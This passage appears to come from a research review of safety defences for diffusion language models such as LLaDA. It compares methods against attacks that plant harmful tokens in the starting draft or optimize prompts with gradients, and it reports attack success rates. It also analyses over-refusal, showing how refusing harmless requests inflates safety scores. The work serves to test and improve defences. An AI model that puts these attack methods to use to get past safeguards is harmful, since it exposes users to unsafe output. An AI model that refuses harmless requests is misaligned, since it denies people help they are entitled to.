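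Lee and colleagues, who tracked how long harmful-looking tokens continued to look harmful inside LLaDA, proposed combining steering with remasking. Steering changes the network's activations during generation, and remasking lets the sampler refill positions it has already written.

These methods change the system's dynamics in different ways:

| Method | What it changes | Comparison with the double well |
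|---|---|---|
| Recovery Alignment | The network's predictions from contaminated drafts | Widens the safe valley or tilts the curve towards it |
| A2D | The network's predictions wherever an answer is harmful | Adds another valley, in which the model stops |
| MOSA | The network's predictions for the middle of the response | Tilts the curve towards safety at the start |
| DiffuGuard, random selection | Which predictions the sampler keeps | Adds noise that fades with time |
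| DiffuGuard, repair | Tokens in blocks that look unsafe | Pushes the draft back when a monitor detects a problem |
| RAEC | Early tokens near the start of the response | Pushes the draft towards refusal and holds it there |
| Steering | The network's activations while the steering is on | Tilts the curve from outside |

Retraining changes what the network does by itself. Steering, repair and RAEC intervene from outside, and the model may still have no tendency to recover without them. To check, a tester can run the defence for the first part of generation, switch it off, disturb the draft, and compare the return rate with that of an undefended draft containing the same tokens. Once steering is off, any remaining benefit must come from the draft's tokens. RAEC switches itself off after its early window, so the original network and sampler handle any later disturbance.

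A reliable outside force can be enough for deployment. But a high return rate under constant steering is not evidence that safe answers are attractors of the model itself.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request has a return rate of 100%, provided that it can overwrite or contradict whatever the tester inserts. Its basin is as wide as possible because every output ends in a refusal. Less extreme over-refusal widens the measured basin for the same reason.

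Suppose training adds four nats to the log-odds of a refusal on every request, harmful or not. If each harmful token in a draft subtracts half a nat, the draft can now contain eight more of them before the chance of refusal drops to its old level. But if the model used to refuse a harmless request 1% of the time, it now refuses it 36% of the time, and a test that uses only harmful requests would miss this increase.

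Recovery Alignment also added roughly four nats on harmful requests, so how the model responds to harmless ones matters for interpreting its curve. Yamabe and Sakuma found that training only on harmful pairs made the model refuse too much, so they added harmless pairs. But they did not report how often the final model refuses harmless requests. Their tests of general ability don't settle this, because a model can choose the right answer in a science quiz and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

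Jeung and colleagues did test this. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they report no false refusals for A2D, while two other training methods made the models refuse more. They also tried 70 unusually long requests of the same kind:

| Model | Answered before training | After ordinary refusal training | After A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 56% | 26% | 47% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46% | 29% | 54% |
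| Dream | 14% | 4% | 13% |

The original LLaDA and Dream both answered slightly more requests than they did with A2D, although the paper describes A2D's compliance as the highest across models. The difference on LLaDA is six requests, so it may be due to chance. With ordinary refusal training, the models answered far fewer requests, and LLaDA was still not safe, since the attack on the starting draft succeeded 80% of the time.

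To compare methods fairly, a tester would set them to the same rate of false refusals before measuring their return rates. This is easiest when a method has an adjustable threshold. A2D, for example, can reject a request before writing anything if the end-of-text token is probable enough at the first masked position. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 gave 1.6% false refusals on XSTest and made refusals six times faster. Lowering it to 0.8 made them 19 times faster but increased false refusals. Each setting would give one point on a curve of return rate against false refusals, and a better method should have a higher curve. For methods without a threshold, a tester could train several versions with different proportions of harmless examples.

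### Testing the improvement

The full return curve shows differences that a single score misses. Without a disturbance, LLaDA gave no harmful answers with either MOSA or Recovery Alignment, but with eight harmful tokens, the rate was 46% with MOSA and 3% with Recovery Alignment. Testing only with 32 tokens can hide an improvement. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced harmful answers from 44% to 26% with four tokens, but only from 97% to 95% with 32.

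The curve should also cover different response lengths. Yamabe and Sakuma found that after Recovery Alignment, harmful answers became more common as the inserted tokens made up a larger share of the response. Sixteen harmful tokens are an eighth of a 128-token answer but half of a 32-token one. A return rate measured at one length may therefore overestimate the rate for shorter answers.

The disturbances used for testing need to differ from those used in training. Recovery Alignment used random selections of tokens from harmful answers in training, and its main test used the same kind of selection from answers to other requests. Two attacks that arrange text differently in the starting draft are a harder test. Their success rates fell from 67% to 1% and from 92% to 36%, so the recovery carried over to both new arrangements, but much less completely to the second. It would also be useful to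 test with unrelated words and whole harmful paragraphs, especially using a sampler that can revise them.

Quality should be measured separately from safety, on both harmful and harmless requests. Random selection in DiffuGuard improves safety but makes the output somewhat less fluent, which is why the method gradually reduces the randomness. Recovery Alignment produced meaningless answers when training became too hard, and a safety judge could easily have accepted them. The people who check the judge's labels should therefore rate coherence as well as harm.

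Finally, a defence should be tested against attackers who know about it. Xie and colleagues redirected three attacks from the start of the response to the middle, where MOSA puts its refusal, and the attacks succeeded only 4% to 5% of the time. But these attacks could change only the prompt, and LLaDA tends to write from left to right, which makes the middle of the response hard to control from the prompt. Yamabe and Sakuma avoided this obstacle by placing harmful tokens directly in the draft. Access to gradients also matters. When Yamabe and Sakuma used the model's gradients to optimize prompts, the attack succeeded on 58% of requests against the original LLaDA and still on 11% after Recovery Alignment.
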